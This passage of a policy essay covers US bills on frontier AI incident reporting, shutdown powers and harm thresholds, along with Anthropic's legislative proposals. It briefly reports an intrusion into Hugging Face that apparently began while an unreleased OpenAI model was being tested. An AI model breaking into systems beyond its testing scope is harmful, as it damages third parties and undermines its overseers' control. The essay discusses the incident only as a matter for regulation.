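Critics mostly compared AEGIS with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, FRONTIER has four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve no harm, and companies would have 72 hours to report one. The government could still act only on large events. Setting a lower threshold for reporting than for intervention makes more sense than using one threshold for both.

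Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but the bill might not cover a similar incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties. The intrusion began during a test and involved an unreleased model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

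By 20 October, Anthropic had told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Two weeks later, Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Trahan began to rework FRONTIER, possibly without Obernolte. An outline she released on 19 November would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. Her new version would also widen incident reporting. By 26 November she had not published the text.

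On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for legislation that differ considerably from the leaked draft. Among other things, the government could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities pass certain limits and safety measures have not kept up. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed, and that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help train its successors.

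A limit on capabilities would let officials act before anyone could point to an imminent disaster, which answers the strongest objection to AEGIS. The debate would then be about which capabilities are too dangerous, and someone would have to write those limits. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI, still thinks the proposal is inadequate, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). With different parties controlling Congress and the White House from January, the scope and timing of any law are uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

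### Why legislators prefer sudden, countable harm

A legislature that fines companies for mishandling a risk has good reasons to start with sudden harms, the simplest being that a court can trace them more easily. After a gas attack that kills 60 people, investigators can look for the attacker's conversations with a chatbot. But if 60 users kill themselves over a year, each will have had other troubles, and nobody may be able to say which of them would have lived without the chatbot, just as it is hard to say which smokers would have lived had they not smoked.

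Companies also want to know in advance what the law covers. Every year from 2027, a state department must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", and must consider how easily companies can apply them and outsiders can check them. The required review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so the law does not require the state to reconsider the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

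Politics partly explains the thresholds. Mowshowitz describes them as a compromise between people who feared AI and wanted them lower and companies that wanted them higher. A high threshold reassures companies that the law won't cover everyday complaints about their products. Before July 2026, legislators who wanted a lower threshold had no example to show that the difference mattered.

These reasons support a high threshold for shutting down a model, because a mistaken shutdown could cost a company billions and deprive millions of people of something useful. They give little support to a high threshold for reporting, because a report takes little effort and regulators learn most from near misses. American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially since 1976, and air safety would have improved much more slowly if officials had heard only about crashes that killed more than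 50 people.

Some harms that fall outside these laws have other remedies. The families of users who died can sue, and two such cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, may clarify whether AI companies owe their users a duty of care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin have proposed treating AI systems as products, so that consumers could sue for harm caused by a developer's carelessness. Police and consumer protection agencies can pursue the thieves who took $2,000 from each victim, although few victims would find it worth hiring a lawyer for that sum.

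A gradual loss of political influence is the hardest harm to fit under any existing law. Election, competition, privacy and labour law each cover part of it. A bill by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal comes closer. It would have the Energy Department collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, include serious erosions of civil liberties and competition as well as loss of control. But a change that takes thirty years may never produce an incident. It also wouldn't give anybody an obvious reason to sue, because each citizen would have lost only a little and no single company would have caused the loss. When courts can't deal with a harm, voters usually have to demand a new law, but here they would be losing the power to get one.
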